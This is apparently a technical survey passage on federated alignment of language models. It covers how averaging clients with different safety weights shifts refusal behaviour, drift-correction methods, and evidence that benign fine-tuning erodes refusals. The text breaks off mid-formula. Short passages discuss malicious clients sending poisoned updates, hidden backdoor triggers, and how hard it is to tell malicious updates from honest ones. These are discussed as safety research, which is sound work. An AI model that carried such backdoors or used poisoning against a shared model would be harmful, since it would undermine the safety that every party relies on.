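# Federated alignment of AI models when clients weigh safety differently

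## What federated alignment is and which safety properties are shared

Federated alignment is a method for tuning one AI language model to human preferences when many separate parties hold the preference data. Each party, or client, trains or rates the shared model on data it keeps to itself. A coordinating server sends out the model and combines what the clients return. Alignment here means the stage of training that fits a model's behaviour to human values, most often helpfulness and harmlessness. The term "federated" goes back to *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without copying it off their phones. Companies and hospitals have since adopted the idea, some because the law forbids them to pool their records.

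Suppose three organisations share one assistant. A tutoring company for schoolchildren cares most that the assistant refuses harmful requests, a firm that sells reference software to pharmacists wants full answers, and a telephone company wants short ones. If a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, the tutoring company would like a gentle refusal and a helpline number, which the pharmacists would find useless. Nobody is acting in bad faith or has made a mistake, but training produces only one model to answer the question.

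### One round of training

*OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for federated training of language models, divides each round of training into four stages. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains its copy on local data, for ten steps per round in the paper's experiments. The client then returns the updated parameters, the numbers that make up the model, but keeps its data. Finally, the server combines the returned copies into a new shared model, a stage called aggregation.

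The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · θₖ

Here θₖ is the parameters that client k returns, nₖ is the number of its training examples, and n is the total across clients. If the tutoring company has 10,000 examples, the pharmacists' supplier 60,000 and the telephone company 30,000, their shares are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The tutoring company cares most about refusals but gets the smallest share, because the formula uses dataset size and has no term for safety. A server can choose other shares. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training towards several aims at once, gives every client an equal share.

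Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can work when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full dataset than either original network. FedAvg relies on this result, since every client begins each round from the same broadcast model. The benefit of a shared starting point weakens as the clients' copies diverge during training, a problem known as client drift.

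Sending a whole language model back and forth takes a lot of bandwidth, so clients usually train a LoRA adapter instead. They leave each large weight matrix W unchanged and learn a small correction to it, the product AB of two thin matrices. Ye and colleagues used an adapter with 4.2 million parameters, 0.06 percent of the base model's 6.7 billion. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately does not give the average of the products, so even FedAvg only approximates the average of what the clients learned.

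### What the clients train towards

The two main kinds of local training are instruction tuning and preference training. In instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests. This makes it useful, but it can also leave it helping with any request, including harmful ones. Preference training therefore normally follows, and in it the model learns from comparisons between answers.

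The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. A reward model is a second network that scores how much people would like an answer. The optimising algorithm is often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the model and uses an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic, which saves memory on a client's hardware, and instead samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses neither a reward model nor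 reinforcement learning. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, making the preferred one relatively more likely while holding the model near its starting point. Ye and colleagues chose DPO for federated use because it needs one fewer training stage and because restarting an unstable run across many clients takes substantial resources.

Each client also needs a way to trade off its different aims, usually a weighted sum. *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a federated version of GRPO, defines the reward as r = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. These objective weights set how much each aim, such as harmlessness, counts inside one client's training. They are easy to confuse with the shares in FedAvg, which set how much each client counts in the combined model.

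For the earlier paracetamol question, a full answer might score 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, while a short refusal might score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9. These numbers are invented.

| Client | Objective weights (harmlessness, helpfulness, brevity) | Full answer | Short refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring company | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Pharmacists' supplier | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
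| Telephone company | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The telephone company favors refusal only because refusals are short. A short, plainly harmful answer (0, 0.9 and 0.9) in place of the full one would score 0.72, slightly above the refusal. So a client can strengthen refusals on one kind of request and weaken them on another without holding any particular view about safety.

### What the clients send, and who they are

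In the designs above, the clients return parameters. Nourzad and colleagues have them send only the adapter, so the server never receives the objective weights used to train it, while Wang and colleagues have them send those weights too.

Clients can also send ratings. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), the server generates answers and sends them to the clients, each of which represents a country or a demographic group. The clients score the answers, and the server combines the scores and runs PPO. Ratings also work when the clients' reward models have different architectures and their parameters therefore can't be averaged. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) addresses that case for models that handle images as well as text.

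*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a third approach, between these two. Each client trains a preference selector, a model that picks the better of two answers. The server aggregates the selectors, uses the result to label pairs of answers generated on the server, and trains the main model on those labels with DPO. In a variant called FedBiscuit, clients with similar preferences train a selector together, and three or five such selectors decide each label by majority vote.

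What clients send affects how the server can keep the model safe. Clients that send parameters change the model directly, and the server has to look for damage in millions of numbers. When clients send ratings or selectors, the server does the final training, so it can add its own safety examples or overrule a vote. There is little evidence that this makes the model safer. Srewa and colleagues measured agreement with opinion surveys, and Wu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and answers, but neither group tested whether the model still refused harmful requests.

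*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) separates cross-silo projects, typically with 2 to 100 organisations, from cross-device projects, with up to ten billion phones or other devices. An organisation is identifiable, nearly always reachable and able to take part in every round, while a device may take part only once, and the server often has no identifier for it. Whoever runs the server can ask an organisation to explain a strange update, or hold it to a contract, but can't do either with a phone. The best-known systems in production run on devices, according to the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), but the safety problems of the three organisations above are cross-silo.

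Most published results on federated alignment come from simulations, in which one laboratory splits public data on its own machines and treats each part as a client. Nourzad and colleagues used 8 clients in their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used 10 or 15, and Wu and colleagues used 53 and 200. The models mostly had between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These simulations can show that an effect exists, but they are a weak guide to its size in a real consortium.

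### Safety properties that every client can want

A shared safety property is a behaviour that every client wants, whatever its objective weights, and that somebody can measure on the combined model. For example, the three organisations can agree that the assistant must not explain how to poison somebody, though they will probably never agree on the ideal answer about paracetamol.

Refusal of harmful requests is the clearest example. Testers send the model a fixed list of such requests, such as AdvBench, and count the refusals. Ye and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training and refused 15.6 percent of AdvBench requests. They trained it with DPO on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, divided among five clients. Federated training with FedAvg raised the refusal rate to 39.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent when one client trained alone. The federated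 model still complied with most of the requests, so it was far from ready for release, but the result shows that federation can improve safety, at least when the clients' data all come from one source.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a model's refusal as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests, as judged by two language models, rises at least 10 percentage points above the original model's. By this measure, further training on harmless data weakened refusal in 84 of 138 models. Each fine-tuning run is roughly equivalent to a single honest client's local training, though the experiment was not federated.

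Low harmfulness scores are another such property. A reward model or a judge grades each answer, so the score also accounts for answers that neither refuse nor fully comply. In the experiment with five clients, models trained with FedAvg and a rival algorithm, SCAFFOLD, both scored 75.9 on the harmlessness part of the HHH benchmark, but they refused 39.0 and 44.8 percent of AdvBench prompts, respectively. An agreement among clients that the model should be "harmless" therefore means little until they choose a test and a passing score.

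Clients may also want a model without hidden triggers, which are phrases that cause harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. This is harder to measure because a test can expose a trigger that the testers thought to try, but a clean result does not rule out others.

### Three causes of lost safety

A combined model can lose a shared safety property because its clients honestly disagree, because training is noisy, or because someone attacks it. All three causes may produce the same symptom, such as a 15-point drop in the refusal rate.

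The three organisations disagree in good faith. Such disagreement often starts in the data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes clients that see only one side of human preferences, such as helpfulness without harmlessness. When preferences differ like this, one model cannot satisfy everybody, as *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) points out. The parties have to decide whose preferences count for how much, whether safety gets a guaranteed minimum, and whether they want a single model at all, because more data and better optimisation will not settle these questions.

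In the method of Nourzad and colleagues, each client recomputes its objective weights at every step from a random batch of prompts. Sampling noise alone can therefore give two clients with the same data and aims different weights, which makes their updates conflict. This effect is called disagreement drift, but despite its name it persists when the clients agree on everything. Larger batches or a penalty on large changes in the weights can reduce it.

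An attacker deliberately trains on harmful data and returns a poisoned update. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports a marked loss of safety when only 20 percent of clients were malicious. The server needs to screen updates or repair the model afterwards rather than negotiate with attackers.

The wrong remedy can do harm. If the server treats disagreement as an attack and discards the update farthest from the others, it may well exclude the tutoring company, the only client that pushes strongly towards refusal. Treating an attack as ordinary disagreement lets the attacker influence the compromise. A penalty that reduces noise in the weights does not protect against poisoned data.

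The server receives only model updates, which don't show what a client intended. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, found honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart because both kinds of client train the model to answer directly and in detail. Some cases also fit none of the three causes neatly. *FedDetox* (2026) concerns honest clients whose raw data, such as everyday emails, contain toxic text that weakens the model's safeguards. These clients don't want a less safe model or mean any harm, and the sensible response is to clean the data before training.

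The server can still partly diagnose the cause by repeating the training with different random seeds and with individual clients left out. If the loss comes and goes between seeds, noise is the likely cause. If it persists across seeds and disappears only when one particular client is left out, that client's contribution is responsible, though the experiment does not establish whether the client is hostile, careless or simply has a different opinion.

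## Predicting what averaging does to clients' different safety weights

Honest disagreement among clients about how much safety matters can make a combined model less safe, even when nobody attacks it and training has no noise. A one-parameter model is enough to show how this happens and when averaging gives a less safe result than training on all the clients' data together.

### One parameter and two clients

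Call the parameter x. At x = 0 the model is as safe as it can be, and at x = 1 it is as helpful as it can be. A client that gives safety the objective weight w minimises

loss(x) = a·w·x² + (1 − w)·(x − 1)²

The first term penalises distance from the safest setting and the second penalises distance from the most helpful one. The constant a sets how steeply the safety penalty climbs compared with the helpfulness penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the client's preferred setting, its local optimum:

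x* = (1 − w) / (a·w + 1 − w)

When a = 1, the denominator is 1 and the local optimum is 1 − w. A cautious client with w = 0.9 ends at 0.1, a permissive client with w = 0.1 ends at 0.9, and their average is 0.5. A single client with the mean weight, 0.5, would also end at 0.5. The same holds for any number of clients, so in this case averaging the clients' models gives the same result as training one model with their mean weight.

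When a = 4, the cautious client ends at 0.1/3.7 = 0.027 and the permissive one at 0.9/1.3 = 0.692, which average to 0.36. Joint training, which minimises the average of the two losses, gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. If the clients had agreed on a safety limit of x ≤ 0.3, joint training would meet it but averaging would not.

The difference arises because the clients' losses are not equally steep. Each client's loss is a parabola with steepness a·w + 1 − w, which is 3.7 for the cautious client and 1.3 for the permissive one. A small move away from its optimum raises the cautious client's loss more, so that client has more influence in joint training, and the joint optimum is (3.7 × 0.027 + 1.3 × 0.692) / 5 = 0.20. The server can tell from a client's finished model where the bottom of its parabola lies but not how steep it is, and a plain average weights both clients equally.

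The error can also go the other way. With a = 1/4, averaging gives 0.64 and joint training gives 0.80, so averaging is safer here. Because a describes the training loss and not damage in the world, the fact that one harmful answer can do great damage doesn't mean safety is always the steep side. A project would have to measure a.

For small disagreements, the gap between averaging and joint training is roughly

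gap ≈ a(a − 1) / (1 + (a − 1)·w̄)³ × Var(w)

where w̄ is the mean safety weight and Var(w) is the variance of the weights across clients. Doubling the spread of the weights therefore roughly quadruples the error. Two clients with weights 0.6 and 0.4 average to 0.208, hardly different from 0.20. For weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1 the formula predicts a gap of 0.12, which is too low (the true gap is 0.16) but still a fair warning.

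### Local steps and client drift

The figure of 0.36 applies when both clients finish training and the server then averages once. McMahan and colleagues placed this one-shot averaging at one end of a family of methods. At the other end, every client takes a single gradient step on all its data before the server averages, which is the same as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the joint loss. FedAvg normally runs between these two extremes.

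Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, worked out where such training settles when the losses are parabolas. With H local steps per round and learning rate η, it settles at an average of the local optima in which each client counts in proportion to

1 − (1 − ηA)^H

Here A is the curvature of the client's loss, which is twice the steepness above: 7.4 for the cautious client and 2.6 for the permissive one. When H = 1 the expression is just ηA, so curvature counts in full and training reaches the joint optimum. As H grows, the expression approaches 1 for both clients and the curvature drops out. With a learning rate of 0.05, the example settles as follows:

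| Local steps per round | Final x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.265 |
| 8 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.314 |
| 20 | 0.349 |
| No limit | 0.360 |

The model meets the safety limit only with eight or fewer local steps. This threshold depends on an invented learning rate, so it is not a rule for real projects.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) called this effect client drift. Each client starts from the shared model and moves towards its own optimum, so the server's average moves towards the mean of those optima instead of the joint optimum. They proved that client drift slows FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Larger batches therefore don't eliminate client drift, although they do reduce disagreement drift.

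Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved a similar result for convex losses, which include parabolas. With one local step, if training settles, it settles at the joint optimum. With more steps, it generally settles elsewhere unless all the clients share the same optimum. They considered that exception unrealistic and remarked that clients who agreed so well would have little reason to train together. In alignment, the exception partly applies, since the three organisations agree about refusing to help a poisoner. But the same parameters also produce the answers about paracetamol, so drift on one question can still change the model's behaviour on the other.

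Lowering the learning rate reduces drift but slows convergence. In the example with ten local steps, cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the final x from 0.314 to 0.214, but each round then leaves 78 percent of the remaining distance to cover, compared with 13 percent before. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (Charles and Konečný, 2020) proves that this trade-off holds generally for quadratic losses. Its experiments found that when communication was scarce, careful tuning of the rate was often enough to get close to the best achievable result. A handful of organisations with fast connections can usually run more rounds than a fleet of phones can, so their simplest remedy is to average more often.

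### How data size sets the tradeoff

So far both clients have had equal shares. FedAvg gives larger shares to clients with more data, and this can matter more than drift. If the permissive client in the example holds more than 66 percent of the data, even exact joint training breaks the limit of 0.3. If the server averages finished models, 41 percent is enough to break it.

The three organisations can go through the same calculation. Leave brevity aside, and rescale each organisation's other two objective weights so that they add up to 1. The safety weights are then 0.67 for the tutoring company, 0.22 for the pharmacists' supplier and 0.40 for the telephone company. With a = 4:

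| Shares (tutoring, pharmacists, telephone) | Joint training | Average of local optima |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| By data size (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Switching from equal shares to shares based on data size raises x by about 0.1, while drift adds about 0.03. The choice of shares determines whether the model meets the limit, and it may be a software default that nobody changed.

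The default weights each client by its share of the data, so the weighted loss equals the loss over all the examples pooled together, and every example counts the same. That makes sense when all the clients hold samples of the same thing, such as handwritten digits, but less so when they disagree about what a good answer is, because a firm with 60,000 pharmacy questions gets six times as much influence over refusals as the tutoring company.

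Data size can also count twice. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers clients that each make the same number of passes through their own data. A client with six times the data takes six times as many local steps, so its model moves further, and the server also gives that move a larger share in the average. With a small learning rate, a client's influence is proportional to its share times its number of steps. For the three organisations, shares of 0.1 (the tutoring company), 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20, and x rises to 0.41.

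Wang, Liu and colleagues called this objective inconsistency, meaning that training settles at the optimum of a different objective from the one the clients agreed to minimise. They proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large, depending on the numbers of steps and on how much the clients differ. Clients also take unequal numbers of steps when the round has a fixed length and some have faster hardware. A higher learning rate increases a client's influence in much the same way. None of this requires bad intent, so a consortium should fix the number of local steps and the learning rate along with the shares.

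### What FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova correct

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's loss:

(μ/2) · ‖θ − θ_shared‖²

This keeps the client's parameters θ close to the shared model it received, and a larger μ keeps them closer. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow clients, whereas FedAvg systems commonly drop those clients. In their most heterogeneous tests, Li and colleagues measured test accuracy 22 percentage points higher on average with FedProx than with FedAvg, but they did not test language models for safety.

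The penalty reduces drift but doesn't remove it. If both clients in the first example train to the end in every round, the combined model settles at 0.33 with μ = 1, at 0.24 with μ = 10 and at 0.21 with μ = 100. No finite μ brings it to 0.20, and a large μ makes every round slower. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) reports the same pattern in convex experiments, where FedProx with a fixed step size converged to a suboptimal point within a few hundred rounds, and with shrinking steps took longer but ended at a better one. In the formula that Mitra and colleagues derived for two clients taking only two local steps each, the error even grows slightly as the penalty gets stronger.

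SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, targets the cause of the drift. At the joint optimum of 0.20, the cautious client's gradient is +1.28, which pushes x down, and the permissive client's is −1.28, which pushes it up. The two cancel when the server averages them, but during local training each client follows only its own gradient. In SCAFFOLD, each client keeps an estimate of its own gradient, called a control variate, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. At every local step, the client subtracts its own estimate from its gradient and adds the average. Here the average is zero, so the cautious client subtracts 1.28, the permissive client adds 1.28, and both stay at 0.20 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) states more generally that, with the ideal correction, all clients converge towards the same optimum.

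SCAFFOLD doubles what each client sends, because the control variate is as large as the set of parameters being trained. Clients also have to store it between rounds, which is easy for an organisation but useless for a phone that takes part only once. Control variates are estimates from an earlier round, so they can push clients away from the optimum even after the shared model has reached it. Mitra and colleagues' method, FedLin, avoids this by collecting fresh gradients before each round, which requires another exchange. Ye and colleagues measured a higher refusal rate with SCAFFOLD than with FedAvg, but their clients' data all came from one source, so the result is weak evidence about clients with different safety weights.

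FedNova, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, corrects for unequal numbers of local steps by dividing each client's update by its step count before averaging. For the three organisations, this restores the agreed shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If all clients take the same number of steps, however, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, and the two clients who train to the end still average to 0.36. Mitra and colleagues showed that when one client takes two local steps and another takes three, FedNova misses the joint optimum at any fixed learning rate, although the error shrinks as the rate falls.

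None of the three methods determines what the joint objective should be. Drift correction makes the outcome match the agreed objective, so it protects safety only if that objective does. A perfect correction takes the three organisations to 0.25 with equal shares and to 0.35 with data-size shares. Each result is correct for its shares, but 0.35 still breaks the limit. When the safety penalty is the shallower one, as with a = 1/4, removing drift moves the two-client model away from safety, from 0.64 to 0.80.

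A trial run with very few local steps per round can test for drift. If it produces a safer model than the normal schedule, drift is part of the problem, and more frequent averaging or SCAFFOLD should help. If the result hardly changes, the clients need to discuss shares and objective weights.

### Averaging language models tuned on different rewards

A language model has billions of parameters, and its loss is no parabola, so it is not obvious that averaging should give a sensible compromise at all. The best evidence that it can comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tuned separate copies of one model, each on a single reward, and then mixed the parameters:

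θ = (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂

Varying λ from 0 to 1 produces a range of models without further training. Training on a weighted mixture of the rewards instead requires a new run for each tradeoff.

For text, Rame and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B with PPO. In the summarisation tests, one reward measured completeness and the other measured faithfulness to the source. Averaged models did better on the two rewards than a straight line between the two specialised models would predict, and their curve passed through the point reached by training on an equal mixture of the rewards. Rame and colleagues also compared whole curves by the area each left uncovered, where less is better. On Reuters news, averaging scored 0.367 and mixed-reward training 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging was marginally ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging therefore came close to mixed-reward training, which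 takes more compute, and neither method was better on both datasets.

They also averaged four models tuned as helpful assistants, but this test did not set safety against helpfulness. All four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in architecture and training.

The results depend on the copies starting from the same pre-trained model, as they do in FedAvg, and on their parameters staying fairly close. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps in two tasks, and the results still held. Conflict between the rewards is a greater worry. Averaging had its largest advantage over mixed-reward training when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, mixed-reward training did better when one of the rewards conflicted with the others, and in image generation, averaging did worse with a reward for explicit content that conflicted with image quality.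 Rame and colleagues expected less favourable results for fully opposed rewards because the models trained on them would end up further apart.

Their theory links this to the one-parameter example. For quadratic rewards, the loss from averaging depends on the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. If the curvatures are equal, as with a = 1, the best mixture is optimal. If each specialised model beats the other by the same margin on its own reward, and both rewards matter equally, their bound limits the loss to 3 percent of that margin for a ratio of 2 and 17 percent for a ratio of 10.

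These guarantees hold for the best λ, which may differ from the shares the clients agreed on. In the example with a = 4, the server can reach the joint optimum of 0.20 by mixing the two finished models, but it has to give the cautious model a weight of 74 percent instead of 50. To meet the limit of 0.3, it has to give that model 59 percent. With many parameters, one coefficient may not suit every direction, but a server that has the clients' finished models can still test a range of mixtures on held-out prompts before choosing one. Rame and colleagues pointed out that their method would suit federated learning because the separate runs need no communication, but they did not test it there.

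Later work looked for better models to average. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-parameter example in which the second reward is four times as steep in one direction. The best compromise is the point (2, −0.6), but averaging two models that each specialise in one reward gives (2, 0). If one model instead trains on a 60/40 mixture of the rewards and the other on a 40/60 mixture, their average is about (2, −0.58). This is encouraging for federated projects, where few clients care about only one aim. Clients that all give safety some weight already train on mixtures, so their average should be closer to the joint optimum than an average of pure specialists would be.

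Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merged the specialised models every m steps and continued training from the merged model, which is essentially FedAvg with rewards in place of clients. Merging at every step reproduces mixed-reward training, and merging once at the end reproduces rewarded soups. They reported better results than both baselines on text summaries, DNA sequences and small molecules. Their error bound assumes convex losses. One part of it tends to grow with m and another can shrink, so they suggested using a moderate m and checking it on validation data. They also argued that training on a combined reward can produce poor results for a minority objective that conflicts with several similar ones. The tutoring company is in roughly that position, so joint training may not always be the right standard for judging averaging.

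*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the mixture between helpfulness and verbosity. Its method generally produced a broader and smoother range of tradeoffs than the comparison methods, while ordinary DPO on mixed data gave one tradeoff per training run.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, is less encouraging. Training against a judge's scores had damaged the model's ability to answer questions by extracting text from a passage. Averaging the model equally with the version from before that training recovered 41 percent of the loss, while a separate round of distillation recovered 84 percent. If averaged models always did at least as well as the straight line predicts, the equal mixture would have recovered at least half the loss on every benchmark. It did so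 on only one of four, with recovery ranging from 21 to 66 percent. The judge's reward did not cover this skill. Refusals could suffer in the same way if no client's reward covers them, and the mixing coefficient would then be a poor predictor of how many remain.

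## Estimating how much safety honest clients remove

Refusals can weaken even when every client wants to keep them, because training on harmless data often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The people running a project need to know how large this loss is before they blame a drop in safety on disagreement or an attacker. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one party tuned a model alone, usually one with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

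### Loss from harmless data

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. Its harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an answer a judge model considers unsafe, rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 69 to 55 percent. Such a large drop after only 100 examples suggests that the training damaged the model as a whole.

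This training changed every parameter, whereas federated clients usually train only a LoRA adapter. With an adapter, the Llama model's harmful-answer rate was 2.4 percent after 100 examples and 44.8 percent after 5,000. Qwen's reached only 9.1 percent. The runs with 5,000 examples are the better guide for a federation. Each run took roughly 785 training steps at the batch size Guo and colleagues used, and a client that takes ten steps per round reaches that number in about 80 rounds.

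How much safety a model loses also depends on the task it learns. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama2-7B 10,000 examples of safety training and then taught it one task at a time with LoRA. Its harmful-answer rate was 66.0 percent after school mathematics, 46.4 percent after Python code and 6.2 percent after sorting film reviews into positive and negative. When they replayed 250 to 500 of the safety examples during this training, all three rates stayed below 1 percent.

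Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, using the same mathematics dataset, GSM8K, and the same judge, Llama Guard 3. Llama-3.1-8B lost hardly any safety, and a Qwen model, which started out much less safe, became safer. For each task, the researchers chose the version of the model with the highest accuracy because a practitioner would probably deploy that one.

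| Model | Harmless data | What was trained | Harmful answers before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, 100 examples | All parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, 100 examples | LoRA adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, 5,000 examples | LoRA adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca, 5,000 examples | LoRA adapter | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |
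| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | LoRA adapter | 5.1% | 6.9% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions | LoRA adapter | 5.1% | 3.6% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | School mathematics | LoRA adapter | 27.0% | 8.5% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

The model that Alssum and colleagues used may have been unusually fragile because its safety came from one short course of training. That can't be the whole explanation, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's safety-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B also lost substantial safety after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems.

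Training settings probably account for some of the disagreement. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe answers from 16 percent to about 5 percent by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. The stopping point also matters. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Knowing the model and dataset is therefore not enough to predict how much safety a project will lose.

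Training on unfamiliar data seems to reduce safety more than training on familiar data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on questions from two similar datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, although the procedure was identical. This suggests that a client whose texts resemble what the model already writes should reduce safety less than a client with an unusual subject or format.

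Refusal tests can also miss part of the loss. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on advice that was sound in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals for breeding by sex. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent, while scores on general alignment tests hardly moved. In a similar experiment, models trained to recommend keeping and sharing research data gave bad advice about app users' private data. Adding general safety examples did not reliably fix this, even at four times the amount of task data, but adding 50 examples about privacy did. In a consortium, one client's sound data could damage the model's behaviour in another client's field, and a check of the first client's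 data would find nothing wrong.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Much of a model's safety may depend on the first few words of its answer, because an answer that begins "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse. Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing damaged models to start with a refusal phrase. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one model, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another that had received more safety training. The models could evidently still refuse, but they no longer began their answers with a refusal.

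Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state of the last layer, at the first word of the answer, from the safe model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusal words, but it would restore most of that preference whatever had caused the loss, because the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word. Their readings from earlier layers are better evidence. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose sooner and higher.

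Another explanation is that safety depends on a small part of the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which safety collapsed after the removal of 3 percent of the weights, chosen for their role in safety. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly small changes in different directions of parameter space affect the model's answers. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of the network, the top one accounted for 49 percent of the combined sensitivity for refusals, but only 27 percent for science questions.

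This creates a puzzle. In a model with billions of parameters, an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss a handful of sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues agree that the first steps may well miss them, but they argue that the curvature of the task's loss then bends the path of training towards them. In their theory, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

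damage ∝ λ · γ² · t⁴

λ is the sharpness of the safety loss in those directions, and γ is the strength of the bending. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. The result is a lower limit that applies only to the early part of training. It assumes that the starting model is already optimal for safety, although Springer and colleagues show that weaker conditions are enough. Models whose safety recovers after the second pass stop following it.

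*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a safety basin, a region of parameter space around the aligned model where safety is nearly constant until it collapses abruptly at the edge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. They first trained a copy on harmful answers to find the "danger direction" in which its parameters moved. Training on the harmless Dolly examples moved the model in the same direction. While the drift in that direction grew from 0 to 6.0, the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. A federated project that tests only its first few rounds could therefore see little change and still be close to the edge.

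These explanations can all be true at once, and they all imply that the training disrupts the model's use of what it learned about harmful requests more than it erases that learning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

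Protecting the sensitive directions in advance may be harder. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing tuned models, cites evidence that safety and capability updates can't be separated linearly, so freezing every safety-related direction might also block some of what the clients want to teach.

### What averaging changes

Suppose every client's update consists of a part c that all clients share and a part uₖ that is particular to client k. With K clients and equal shares, the averaged update is

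c + (u₁ + … + u_K) / K
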